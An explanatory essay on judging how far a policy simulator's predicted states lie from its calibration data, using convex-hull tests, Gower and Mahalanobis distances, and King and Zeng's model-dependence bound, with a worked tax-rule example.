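# Measuring how far a proposed policy lies from the support of calibration data

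## What is compared: the policy, the states it leads to, and the data

A policy simulator is a model that predicts how a population or an economy moves from one state to the next under a given policy. An analyst fits its behavioural parameters, such as how much people cut their working hours when taxes rise, to past observations, called the calibration data. The fitted model then returns a prediction for any policy, including one that would push people into conditions nobody has recorded. In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, the political scientists King and Zeng (2006) warned that conclusions about such conditions can rest on modelling assumptions few people would defend, even when the model fits the data well. In their example, an analyst with American time series can reasonably ask how much a president's approval would drop if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same model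 will also produce a figure for a rise of 200 points. The confidence interval around that figure is wider, but it is still calculated on the assumption that the model is right. Analysts measure how far a query lies from the data to separate reasonable queries from absurd ones, including the many cases where the difference is less obvious.

### A tax rule and a record of region-years

In an illustrative example, an analyst fits a simulator to 200 region-years of data, the yearly records of 20 regions over ten years. The state is the set of variables that describe a region at one time, here its average tax rate and average weekly hours worked. Tax rates in the data range from 20 to 40 per cent and hours from 30 to 42, with the centre at 30 per cent and 36 hours. A designer, who may be a person or an optimisation program, proposes a new tax rule.

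That rule is a policy: it sets an action, here next year's tax rate, given the current state. Suppose it has the form

next year's rate = 30 + k × (hours − 36),

so that the government taxes more when people work long hours and less in a slump. The numbers 30, 36 and k are the policy parameters. A path of rates fixed in advance, whatever happens to hours, is the simplest kind of policy.

The observed distribution is how often each state, or each state and action together, occurs in the calibration data. The induced distribution is how often each would occur if the proposed policy were in force. *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization* (Touati, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a paper on training programs to act by trial and error, defines the induced distribution by adding up the probability of being in a state over all future periods, with less weight on later ones.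 Multiplying by the probability that the policy takes a given action in that state gives the distribution over states and actions together. Nobody can sample from the induced distribution without running the policy, so a tax analyst usually computes it with the simulator, the model whose reliability is in doubt. If the simulator underestimates how far hours would fall, it may also underestimate how far the policy's states lie from the data.

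Support is the set of states, or of states and actions, that the process behind the data can produce with positive probability (positive density, for a continuous quantity such as a tax rate). *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a retail example of what data cannot reveal outside their support. A retailer fits a demand simulator to past sales and uses it to choose each store's orders. When a store keeps its old order and sells out, the retailer does not learn whether a larger order would have sold too. If customers' response changes only at order sizes the store never places, refitting the simulator to the store's own sales will not reveal the change. Likewise, a treasury that has never set a tax rate above 40 per cent cannot tell from its own data whether taxpayers would respond differently at 50 per cent.

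### Three distances

"How different is the new policy?" can mean three things, and analysts who do not say which they mean talk past each other.

Parameter distance measures how much two rules differ on paper by comparing the numbers that specify them. If the designer raises k from 0.5 to 1.5, the distance is 1, and calculating it requires neither data nor a simulator. However, the calibration data often contain no parameter values to compare with. They record tax rates and hours but not k, and past governments may have followed no explicit rule.

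The action distance measures how differently two rules act in the same state. At 36 hours both versions of the rule set 30 per cent, so the distance is zero. At 40 hours the old version sets 32 per cent and the new one 36. Because the distance varies by state, a single figure for the whole rule requires an average over states, and the analyst has to choose the weights. Weighting by the observed distribution can hide a large difference in states that were rare in the past but would be common under the new rule. A rule can also be compared with the record instead of with another rule, by checking whether past governments ever took the same action in the same state.

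State distance measures how far the states a policy leads to are from those in the record. To calculate it, the analyst must simulate the policy year by year and compare the states the region reaches with the observed ones. This distance bears most directly on the simulator's use, because the simulator has to predict behaviour in the states the policy reaches.

*Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2022) orders these comparisons from strictest to loosest. Two policies with the same parameters take the same actions in every state, and two policies that take the same actions produce the same transitions between states. The converses do not hold, because policies with different parameters can take the same actions, and policies that take different actions can produce the same transitions. The theorem covers only exact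 equality, so it does not show that policies with nearly equal parameters reach nearly the same states, and often they do not.

Different actions can have much the same result. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated football match in which one player idles at the back while the others attack. If that player starts to act at random, a measure based on actions shows a large change, though the team's play is the same. Such a measure may also understate a change in the states a policy leads to. Several popular training methods keep each new policy close to the last one in its action probabilities, because the distribution of states is hard to measure. Touati and colleagues argue that this may not be enough once the effects of small changes in actions build up over a long horizon.

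A comparison of states can still miss how far apart they are. In a grid-world from Fu and colleagues, one route follows the upper boundary and shares no squares with two other routes, only one of which stays near the upper edge. A measure that compares only how often each square is visited gives both of those routes the same score against the first. Similarly, in the tax case, a rule that leads to a steady 41 per cent and a rule that leads to a steady 70 per cent both fall entirely outside the record, and only a measure that includes the distance between states will separate them.

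### Why distance matters: a bound on disagreement

The best general reason to care about distance is a short proof by King and Zeng about model dependence, which is how much the prediction changes between models that fit the data about equally well. The proof compares two models, g₁ and g₂, at the state in question, x, and at the centre of the data, X\*. It assumes that the models give about the same prediction at X\*, where data are plentiful. It also assumes a limit on each model's steepness, called a Lipschitz condition. Between any two points, the prediction changes by at most L₁ (for g₁) or L₂ (for g₂) times the distance between them.

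Now go from one model's prediction at x to the other's by a detour through the centre. Start at g₁'s prediction for x and follow that model back to X\*; the prediction changes by at most L₁ times the distance. Cross over to g₂ at X\*, which costs almost nothing, because the models agree there. Then follow g₂ out to x again, at a cost of at most L₂ times the distance. The direct gap between the two predictions cannot exceed the total length of the detour, so

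|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − X\*|, approximately.

Suppose two models predict weekly hours from the tax rate alone, and both give 36 hours at 30 per cent. In the straight-line model, hours fall by 0.2 for each point of tax. The curved model subtracts a further 0.005 times the squared distance from 30. Between 20 and 40 per cent, the two models never differ by more than half an hour, which ordinary variation between regions could easily hide. Between 20 and 60 per cent, their steepest slopes are 0.2 and 0.5 hours per point, so L₁ + L₂ is 0.7.

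| Tax rate | Straight-line model | Curved model | Actual gap | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 35.6 hours | 35.58 hours | 0.02 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 40% | 34 hours | 33.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 7 hours |
| 60% | 30 hours | 25.5 hours | 4.5 hours | 21 hours |

The bound is loose because it limits the size of the slopes but not their direction. It therefore allows for one model in which hours rise with tax and another in which they fall. An analyst who assumes that hours never rise with tax could lower the bound at a 60 per cent tax rate from 21 hours to 15.

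More important, the bound limits how far two models can disagree, but it does not predict how wrong either of them is. If the straight line is true, its error at 60 per cent is zero, however large the bound. Two models can also agree perfectly at 60 per cent and both be badly wrong, if people there respond in a way that neither model includes. King and Zeng (2009) accept in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that their checks of model dependence are irrelevant for someone who can rule out every model but the true one. Hardly any analyst of tax policy can do that.

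The steepness condition deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It excludes sudden jumps, such as a benefit that families lose entirely at one income threshold, unless the analyst codes the threshold as a variable. It must also hold all the way out to x, where there are no data to check it. King and Zeng call it a weak assumption, which it is for the models social scientists commonly fit, but L₁ and L₂ are properties of those models, and the real economy may not conform to either.

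Bounding the true value requires a stronger assumption. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) assume that the slope of the true relationship outside the support stays within the range it takes inside, and derive upper and lower limits from that. Suppose the curved model is true and the data determine it between 20 and 40 per cent, where its slope runs from −0.1 to −0.3. Hours are 33.5 at 40 per cent, so the assumption puts them between 27.5 and 31.5 at 60 per cent. The true figure is 25.5, which falls outside the interval because the curve keeps getting steeper beyond 40 per cent, contrary to the assumption.

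### Regions that cannot occur and regions that did not

No region-year in the example has a tax rate above 40 per cent. The constitution may forbid such rates, in which case the gap is structural and, as *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) points out, even an infinite sample would not fill it. Or the law may allow them, but governments use them only once in several hundred region-years. The support then includes high rates, and the sample lacks them because the record is too short.

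We cannot tell which it is from the data alone. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) gives a table of people classified by two background traits and by whether they took some action. In one group all 15 people took it, so the cell for those who did not is empty. The group could come from a population in which such people cannot do otherwise, or from one in which each of them has a 1 per cent chance of doing otherwise. In the second population, a sample of 15 would still show an empty cell 86 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power 15), and the group would need about 300 people for a 95 per cent chance of at least one exception. Distinguishing the two populations requires background knowledge, which in the tax case comes from a reading of the constitution.

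More data, or a statistical model that uses information from neighbouring cases, can repair a sampling gap. Zivich and colleagues suggest four options for a structural gap: narrowing the population, changing the question, reporting bounds instead of a single estimate, or relying on an assumed functional form.

Tax rates are continuous and no two region-years have exactly the same one, so whether 38.7 per cent counts as present in the data depends on how wide a band around it the analyst accepts. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) shows that this applies to continuous treatments in general, because whether a value is judged poorly represented depends on how the density is estimated. Flexible software does not remove the problem. When Zivich and colleagues applied a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to their table, the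 empty cell caused little trouble if each final group had to contain at least ten observations, but with a minimum of five the method could return a probability of exactly zero and the estimate broke down.

Political scientists have argued over which kind of gap a diagnostic should detect. King and Zeng's tests include checking whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the data. Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A comment on diagnostic tools for counterfactual inference*, ran simulations in which these tests reported extrapolation where it posed no risk of bias. The problem worsened with fewer data points per variable. King and Zeng replied that their critics had replaced the data with an assumed population. Suppose the observations are 0, 1 and 3. The value 200 is inside the support if we assume a Poisson distribution, which gives every whole number from zero up some probability,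 and every real number is inside it if we assume a normal distribution.

King and Zeng have the stronger argument on how far a prediction depends on the available data, because a region without data is uninformative whatever the reason for the gap. Sambanis and Michaelides are right that a gap does not establish bias, and a ministry deciding whether to wait for more data still has to know which kind of gap it faces.

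### The choice of variables

Every distance so far depends on which variables are included, and changing them can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the new rule leads to a tax rate of 35 per cent and 38 hours, a combination that occurs often in the data. If the state also includes the unemployment rate, and the rule leads to 12 per cent unemployment while every region-year with a similar tax rate and hours had less than 6 per cent, the same policy is far from the same data. In their reply, King and Zeng consider this correct, since a question that sets more conditions at once is harder to answer from experience. They add that the analyst must choose the right variables before applying any diagnostic.

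That advice is sound but hard to follow. Variables irrelevant to the outcome can make a harmless policy look remote, and King and Zeng give the same warning about squared terms and products of variables that do not belong in the relationship. Leaving out a variable that matters is worse, because nothing in the calculation will reveal the omission. In the system that Parikh and colleagues study, outcomes depend on a hidden variable that the simulator has averaged out and whose distribution shifts after calibration. A region at 30 per cent tax and 36 hours sits at the exact centre of the record, so its measured distance is zero, but the simulator can still be wrong there if cheap childcare has since changed how parents respond to taxes.

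## Convex-hull checks and the share of data nearby

With one variable, the range of the data separates interpolation from extrapolation. If the record contains tax rates from 20 to 40 per cent, a prediction for 35 per cent is an interpolation and a prediction for 45 per cent is an extrapolation. With several variables, statisticians usually call a prediction an interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the data and an extrapolation if it falls outside. The hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the data points, and a set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. On a scatter plot of two variables, the hull is the polygon that a rubber band would form around the points.

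*When Can History Be Our Guide?* (King and Zeng, 2007) uses an example about foreign aid to show why this boundary matters. Suppose the data cover countries that had one natural disaster in a year and countries that had three. An analyst estimates the aid that goes to a country with two disasters by drawing a curve between the two known amounts. As long as the curve does not bend too sharply or too often, the estimate cannot fall far outside the range between them. A country with four disasters has a known amount on only one side, so a single bend in the curve can change the estimate a lot. Points outside the hull also tend to lie farther from the data, so the bound on model dependence is generally looser there.

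### The membership test

With more than a few variables, it is infeasible to compute the hull and then check whether the proposed point lies inside it. According to King and Zeng, the number of faces can grow on the order of n to the power d/2, where n is the number of observations and d the number of variables. For 200 region-years and ten variables, that is about 320 billion faces. Even with a list of the faces, it would still be hard to determine where the point lies relative to them.

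King and Zeng's solution never constructs the hull. A point x lies inside the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the observations x₁, …, xₙ, with weights that are never negative and that sum to one:

γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ = x, with γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₙ = 1 and every γᵢ ≥ 0.

Finding such weights is a linear programme, a problem in which the unknowns must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. There is usually also a quantity to minimise, but here any set of weights that satisfies the constraints will do. The membership test therefore needs only phase I, the stage in which standard software first searches for a solution that meets the constraints. If the search fails, the point is outside. With ten variables and 200 region-years, there are eleven equations and 200 unknowns, which a computer handles in seconds. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) applies the same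 phase I test to new cases that a trained model must predict.

A case with two variables can be worked by hand. Suppose the outermost region-years in the tax example are A (20 per cent tax, 36 hours), B (30 per cent, 42 hours), C (40 per cent, 36 hours) and D (30 per cent, 30 hours), and the other 196 lie within the diamond they form. In a region where people work 40 hours, the old rule (k = 0.5) sets a rate of 32 per cent and the new rule (k = 1.5) sets 36 per cent. Assume for now that hours stay at 40.

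The old rule's state, a tax rate of 32 per cent and 40 hours, is inside the hull. Weights of 2/3 on B, 4/15 on C and 1/15 on A give a tax rate of 20 + 10.67 + 1.33 = 32 per cent and hours of 28 + 9.6 + 2.4 = 40.

The new rule's state, 36 per cent and 40 hours, is outside the convex hull. Among the four corners, only B, at 42 hours, has more than 36 hours, so an average of 40 needs a weight of at least 4/6 on B. Only C, at 40 per cent, has a tax rate above 30 per cent, so an average of 36 needs a weight of at least 0.6 on C. These two weights sum to at least 1.27, but the weights in an average must sum to one. Using the other 196 region-years would not help, because each is itself a weighted average of the corners. The tax rate and the hours are both well within their recorded ranges, so an analyst who checked each variable separately would have missed that the combination is unprecedented.

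The designer can use the same arithmetic to find the largest policy parameter k that keeps the rule inside the hull at 40 hours. With 2/3 of the weight on B, at most 1/3 is left for C, so the highest rate inside the hull is 33.3 per cent and k can be at most 0.83.

However, hours would probably not stay at 40. At a 36 per cent rate the hull extends up to 38.4 hours, so a fall of 1.6 hours would bring the region back inside. In the straight-line simulator, hours fall by 0.2 for each point of tax, so the extra four points reduce hours by only 0.8 and the region remains outside. A response more than twice as strong would put it inside the hull. The test is therefore worth repeating with a weaker and a stronger response.

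### Counting the observations nearby

The membership test gives a yes or a no, and a point can be inside the hull with hardly any data around it. King and Zeng therefore add a measure of distance between two points, based on one by the statistician Gower. For each variable, take the absolute difference between the points and divide it by the variable's range in the data, then average the results:

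G² = (1/d) × (|difference in variable 1| / range of variable 1 + … + |difference in variable d| / range of variable d).

A distance of 0 means that the points are identical, and a distance of 0.3 is like travelling 30 per cent of the way across the data. If the distance from a proposed state to any observation exceeds 1, the state must be outside the hull, because at least one variable differs by more than its range in the data.

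The new rule's state differs from a region-year with 31 per cent tax and 38 hours by 5 points of tax (a quarter of the 20-point range) and 2 hours (a sixth of the 12-hour range), so the distance is about 0.21. The old rule's state differs from it by 1 point of tax and also 2 hours, so its distance is 0.11.

To turn 200 such distances into one figure, King and Zeng compute the share of observations within one geometric variability of the proposed state. They describe this threshold as roughly the average distance between all pairs of observations, but it may be half that average. By their own account, it equals the variance when there is a single variable and distances are squared in the ordinary way, and the variance is half the average squared difference between pairs. An analyst who computes the threshold by hand should report whether it is the full average or half of it. If the threshold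 is 0.12 in the tax data, the region-year above is near the old rule's state but not the new one's.

King and Zeng offer this as a rule of thumb and say that someone with more confidence in the model could use 1.5 or 2 geometric variabilities. They prefer to graph the share of the data within every possible distance when space permits.

Because the measure averages over variables, a large gap in one counts for less as the analyst adds others. A region-year that matches the proposed state on nine variables but sits at the opposite end of the range on the tenth has a distance of only 0.1. This weakness matters a good deal in policy work because many reforms change one variable a lot and most others little. It is therefore worth reporting the largest gap in any single variable alongside the average.

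### Democracies and autocracies

King and Zeng applied both checks to one of the most common questions in political science, the effect of democracy. They used data the State Failure Task Force had assembled to predict state collapse. The variables were trade openness, infant mortality, the share of the population in the military, population density, the effectiveness of the legislature, and whether the country was an autocracy, a partial democracy or a full democracy.

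They began with four questions whose answers they thought obvious. Canada as an autocracy in 1996, with its other characteristics unchanged, was outside the hull because no autocracy in the record was similar enough. Saudi Arabia as a full democracy in 1996 was also outside. Poland as an autocracy in 1990, just after it became a democracy, and Hungary as a full democracy in 1989, just before it became one, were both inside. The distances were consistent with these results. About 25 per cent of the data lay within 0.1 of the democratic Hungary, a distance close to the geometric variability of 0.1176, and essentially none lay that close to the democratic Saudi Arabia. About a quarter of the country-years lay within 0.15 of the autocratic Poland, but only a few lay that close to the autocratic Canada.

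King and Zeng then changed every autocracy in the data to a full democracy and every full democracy to an autocracy, one country-year at a time. Only 28.4 per cent of the 5,814 switched cases fell inside the hull. They also examined switches involving partial democracies. In the table, an observation is nearby if it lies within a distance of 0.1 from the switched case.

| Switch | Country-years | Inside the hull | Average share of data nearby, all cases | Average share nearby, cases inside the hull |
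|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% | 2.4% | 8.2% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% | 12.3% | 14.7% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% | 4.2% | 6.0% |

Whether a switch falls inside the hull depends on its direction as well as its size. Full democracies turned into autocracies fall inside three times as often as autocracies turned into full democracies. A single figure for "the effect of democracy" averages over both kinds of case, so it doesn't show this difference.

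King and Zeng conclude that most inferences in this field depend more on modelling assumptions than on data. For the switch from autocracy to partial democracy, they regard 95.8 per cent of the observations as of little help. That is a harsh reading, because the three kinds of regime together account for 7,190 country-years, and the remaining 4.2 per cent is still about 300, a sample size many social scientists would welcome. But those 300 country-years may come from only ten countries followed for thirty years, and successive years in one country are far from independent.

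The study also changes the regime while holding everything else fixed, which puts the switched cases farther from the data than real transitions would be. A country that became democratic might also trade more and reduce infant mortality. King and Zeng suggest that researchers study such joint changes because they are closer to what happens in the world. A policy simulator moves all the variables together, so an analyst should test the states it predicts rather than past states with one variable changed.

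### A test that fails too many cases?

King and Zeng's second application was a study of United Nations peacebuilding by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis. They made 122 checks, each of which reversed the UN's decision on whether to intervene in one civil war and left everything else unchanged. King and Zeng report in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* that the reversed cases were far from the data, which suggested that other reasonable models would give different answers. They easily found one that let the effect of UN intervention vary with the length of the war. It fitted about as well as the original model and led to different conclusions. Doyle and Sambanis replied that their own model fitted better. The episode supports the test, but it is a single case chosen by the test's inventors.

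Sambanis made a more general criticism with Alexander Michaelides, concluding from simulation experiments that the tests are too severe for many data sets in political science. In the experiments, one of which had ten variables, the tests indicated extrapolation even though there was no risk of bias, and did so more often when there were fewer observations per variable. According to King and Zeng, the experiments drew the treated and untreated cases from the same population, and each case had a probability of exactly 0.5 of receiving the treatment. A comparison of the two groups would therefore be unbiased on average, whatever the shape of the hull.

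A new observation from the same population as the data can still fall outside their convex hull, and the chance of this rises with the number of variables. With 20 observations of one variable, a new one is the highest or lowest of the 21 with a probability of 2/21, so it falls outside the hull 9.5 per cent of the time. With ten independent variables, it stays within the recorded range on all of them with a probability of (19/21)¹⁰, or 37 per cent. At least 63 per cent of new observations therefore fall outside the hull, which is smaller than the box formed by the separate ranges. With 200 observations, the figures are 1 per cent for one variable and at least 9.5 per cent for ten.

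King and Zeng replied that the test reports more extrapolation in such cases because there is more. If an analyst divides each of ten variables into ten bins and calls two points close when they share a bin on every variable, filling the space takes 10¹⁰ observations, so 1,000 observations leave almost all of it empty. They reran the simulation with 2 to 11 variables and up to 500 observations, and measured the average distance from a point in one group to the closest point in the other. Both this distance and the share of points outside the hull grew with fewer observations or more variables. They added that a researcher who pairs cases with identical characteristics, then treats one of each pair at random, has no extrapolation. In their view, the test had correctly identified a weakness of the simpler experiment.

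The rerun shows that the test responds to real sparseness, but it does not answer the objection about bias, which King and Zeng partly concede. They accept that when the variables have nothing to do with who receives the treatment, dropping the cases outside the hull wastes data and removes no bias. Sambanis and Michaelides' result may not carry over to tax policy, because it depends on the treatment being assigned at random, so that treated and untreated cases differ only by chance. A new tax rule moves regions systematically into states that the old rules did not produce, and the errors there may not cancel out.

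### Empty regions and stray observations

A policy can also pass the convex-hull test and still be far from the data. Suppose half the regions have always had tax rates between 20 and 25 per cent, and the other half between 35 and 40. A rate of 30 per cent is inside the hull but 5 points from the nearest observation, while 41 per cent is outside it and only 1 point away. More data will not correct this if governments never choose the rates in between, because as the sample grows, the hull comes to contain the whole support and any gaps inside it.

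The political scientist Philip Schrodt raised this objection in 2007. King and Zeng replied that they had already mentioned it and that such cases take up only a tiny fraction of the space of possible questions. That fraction is tiny when the space includes every logically possible question, most of which nobody would ask. Policy designers tend to propose policies close to past experience, and a country that has switched between two tax regimes has a gap in its data where a compromise between them would fall. King and Zeng's practical advice is better than this defence. Where gaps are a serious risk, they recommend treating a point inside the hull as unsupported unless enough observations lie within about 0.1 of it on the Gower measure.

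Outliers are the other danger. If the tax data also included a single wartime region-year, E, with a 60 per cent rate and 36 hours, the new rule's state of 36 per cent and 40 hours would move from outside the hull to inside it, because weights of 11/15 on B, 1/5 on E and 1/15 on D reproduce it exactly. Yet the nearest observations would be no nearer than before. The outlier would also distort the Gower distance by doubling the range of tax rates from 20 points to 40, which halves the weight of every difference in tax.

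King and Zeng assume that the analyst has already removed outliers. They add that if outliers remain, a finding that a point is outside the hull is more convincing, since even the stretched hull does not reach it. Removing outliers is not always wise in policy work, because the war year may be the country's only evidence about high taxes. A sensible compromise is to run the test with and without the outliers and report any proposal whose result changes.

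### Many variables

Simulators often describe the state with dozens or hundreds of variables, and with that many, a convex-hull check no longer distinguishes between proposals. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in any data set with more than 100 dimensions, interpolation "almost surely never happens". They add that whether a model is interpolating or extrapolating is then a doubtful guide to how well it will perform on new cases.

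*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains the geometry in two dimensions. If every observation lies on a circle, the polygon through any sample touches the circle only at its corners, so each new observation falls outside the sample's convex hull. Two-dimensional data seldom look like that, but in many dimensions most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so new points tend to fall outside the hull as they do on the circle.

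Sambanis and Michaelides cited a bound by the mathematician Elekes that shows how much data the hull needs. If states are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the hull of n observations fills at most n/2ᵈ of the ball, so a new state has at most that chance of falling inside the hull. The proof uses n smaller balls, each with the line from the centre of the large ball to one observation as its diameter. Together the smaller balls cover the hull. If a point x lies outside all of them, every observation is on the centre's side of the plane that passes through x at right angles to the line from the centre to x, so no weighted average of observations can reach x. Each smaller ball has at most half the radius of the large one and therefore at most 1/2ᵈ of its volume, so all n together fill at most n/2ᵈ of it.

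With 200 region-years and ten variables, the chance is at most 20 per cent. With twenty variables it is at most 0.02 per cent. For an even chance, the analyst needs at least 2ᵈ⁻¹ observations:

| Variables in the state | Fewest observations for an even chance of falling inside the hull |
|---|---|
| 10 | 512 |
| 30 | 536,870,912 |

Twenty regions that each supply one observation a year would take about 27 million years to reach the second figure. Both figures are minimums, and the true requirement may be much larger. A point inside the hull may also have no data near it, since the first figure, 512 observations, is far smaller than the 10¹⁰ needed to put data close to every point in ten dimensions.

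King and Zeng object that the bound does not apply to the cases their critics tested. It concerns points drawn at random from a bounded population, whereas each switched case copies an actual observation in every respect but one. The bound is also uninformative when there are few variables. For 500 observations and two variables, it gives an upper limit of 125 on a probability, even though no probability can exceed 1. These objections are correct, but they protect a simulator less, because a new policy can change every variable at once and the resulting states may not resemble any single observation.

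The best-known examples of prediction outside the hull come from image recognition. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, lies outside the hull of the training images, but close to it. Training sets the boundaries between classes, such as cats and dogs, inside the hull, and the way those boundaries extend a short distance beyond it determines how the model classifies the test images.

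*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) defines any use of a model outside the hull as extrapolation, even when the distance is so short that some people would prefer to call it interpolation. Another argument for calling it interpolation is that the images would fall inside the hull if described by more meaningful features than pixels, but the test images remain outside even when described by the features that trained models extract.

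Good performance on such images is evidence that predictions outside the hull can be accurate. It is weak evidence about policy, because the test images come from the same source as the training images and fall outside the hull only because the space has so many dimensions. A 50 per cent tax rate in a country that has never gone above 40 is outside because it exceeds every rate in the data. With 100 state variables, the membership test puts both cases outside the hull and doesn't distinguish between them.

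Measuring a proposed state's distance from the hull recovers some of the information that the exact test loses. The analyst finds the weights that come closest to reproducing the state and reports the remaining gap. For the new tax rule at 40 hours, the gap is 2.7 points of tax if hours are held fixed. Measuring distance also helps when accounting identities tie economic variables together. If consumption and saving always sum to income in the record, the hull is flat in that direction, and a proposed state that misses the identity by a rounding error fails the exact test even though its distance from the hull is tiny.

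Using fewer variables helps more. If the simulator predicts hours from the tax rate, wages and childcare costs, a test that uses 200 region-years of data on those three variables can still distinguish between proposals.

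## Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state lies from the centre of the data, in units that account for each variable's spread and the correlations between variables. The convex hull and the Gower distance make little use of how variables move together in most of the data, because the hull's boundary depends only on the outermost observations and the Gower distance treats each variable separately. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced his measure in 1936, after working on how to compare skulls from their measurements.

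### The formula and a worked example

The squared distance is

D² = (x − m)′S⁻¹(x − m).

The proposed state x is a column of numbers, one for each variable, and m is the column of averages in the data. Their difference is the state's deviation from the average on each variable. S is the covariance matrix, a table with each variable's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, is the matrix version of dividing by the variance, and the prime turns the column into a row so that the product is a single number. With one variable, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, a deviation of a given size adds more to D in directions where the data vary less.

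For two variables with correlation r, whose deviations in standard deviations are z₁ and z₂, the formula reduces to

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose that in the 200 region-years, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points for tax rates and 1.8 hours for weekly hours, and the two have a correlation of −0.8 because people worked less where taxes were high. One policy leads to a tax rate of 33 per cent and 37.8 hours, both one standard deviation above average. Its D² is (1 + 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 10. Another policy leads to the same tax rate but 34.2 hours, which is one standard deviation below average. Its D² is (1 − 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 1.1.

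In plain standard deviations, both states are 1.4 from the centre. Both are also within the recorded ranges and inside the convex hull. But the data contain many states with high taxes and short hours and few with high taxes and long hours.

If the data are multivariate normal (Gaussian), D² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per variable. For two variables, the probability of a value at least as large as D² is e^(−D²/2), which is about 0.7 per cent for the first state and 57 per cent for the second.

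Etherington (2019), in *Mahalanobis distances and ecological niche modelling*, traced a common error to a 1993 study of black bears that used one degree of freedom too few. Later papers and at least one popular software package repeated it. In the tax example, the error would reduce the two probabilities to 0.16 per cent and 29 per cent, making both states look more remote than they are. Etherington recommends reporting the probability instead of D² because D² grows with the number of variables. A D² of 10 is remote for two variables, but with ten variables 44 per cent of normally distributed data lie at least that far out.

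### Leverage

Analysts who run regressions already use this distance under another name. In a linear regression with an intercept and n observations, the leverage of a state is

h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1),

and the variance of the predicted average outcome there is h times the variance of the regression's errors. Small mistakes in the estimated slopes matter more farther from the centre, especially in directions where the data hardly vary and so determine the slopes poorly.

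Suppose an analyst predicts next year's hours from this year's tax rate and hours. Leverage is 0.005 at the centre, 0.011 at 33 per cent and 34.2 hours, and 0.055 at 33 per cent and 37.8 hours. The standard error of the predicted average is therefore 3.3 times as large at the last state as at the centre. But the forecast interval for a single region is only 2.5 per cent wider, because it also includes the ordinary variation between regions, which is much larger. An analyst who looked only at forecast intervals would hardly notice that the state was unusual. Neither the standard error nor the forecast interval accounts for model dependence.

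*Application of AI in Tablet Development*, a study that predicts properties of pharmaceutical tablets, checks for extrapolation using leverage, Mahalanobis distance, the average distance to the nearest observations, and the range of each variable. The study computes Mahalanobis distance after reducing the number of dimensions, so the result can disagree with leverage. When both measures use the same variables and data, they always rank states in the same order, so their agreement is not additional evidence.

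### When one ellipse does not fit the data

With two variables, all states with the same D² lie on an ellipse around the centre. D² is misleading when the data don't form a roughly elliptical cloud.

**Clusters.** In the earlier example, two tax regimes are equally common, one with rates of 20 to 25 per cent and the other with rates of 35 to 40. A rate of 30 per cent, in the gap between them, is the exact average, so its D² is zero, the best possible score. A rate of 22.5 per cent, in the middle of a cluster, has a worse score of about 1. The usual fix is to measure the distance to each cluster's centre, using the spread within that cluster, and keep the smallest. If rates are spread evenly within the clusters, this raises the D² of a 30 per cent rate to 27.

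The repair divides the data among several covariance matrices, so each is estimated from fewer observations. Using one matrix for all clusters avoids this but assumes they have the same shape. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) tested that assumption on the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that their covariances differed by more than sampling error would explain. It proposes giving each cluster its own matrix, estimated partly from the other clusters' data. A model with several Gaussians can also miss outliers by overfitting a tight group of them, as *Robust subspace methods for outlier detection in genomic data* warns. For example, three wartime years with a 60 per cent tax rate could form their own cluster, and a proposed rate of 60 per cent would then be measured as close to the data.

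These data have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The four region-years at the corners of the hull each have a D² of 30.9, a value that normal data would reach or exceed about once in 5 million observations. Here it occurs four times in 200. The normal distribution also gives a probability of 0.7 per cent for a D² of 10 or more, which is too low because the corners alone make up 2 per cent of the data. Without assuming a distribution, we know only that at most 20 per cent of states can have a D² of 10 or more, because the average D² with two variables is 2. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the features image classifiers extract also depart from normality. They vary in size differently from samples drawn from the fitted Gaussians, which made Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

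A simple fix is to report the share of actual observations with a D² at least as large as the proposed state's. This share does not separate states beyond the outermost observation, because it is zero for all of them.

**Outliers.** Suppose the data also include the wartime region-year with a 60 per cent tax rate and 36 hours. This one observation raises the standard deviation of tax rates from 3 to 3.7 points and weakens the correlation from −0.8 to −0.65. The D² of the state at 33 per cent and 37.8 hours falls from 10 to 4.6, and its chi-square probability rises from 0.7 to 10 per cent. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) starts from the same problem in image recognition, where outliers can make unfamiliar points appear closer to the data.

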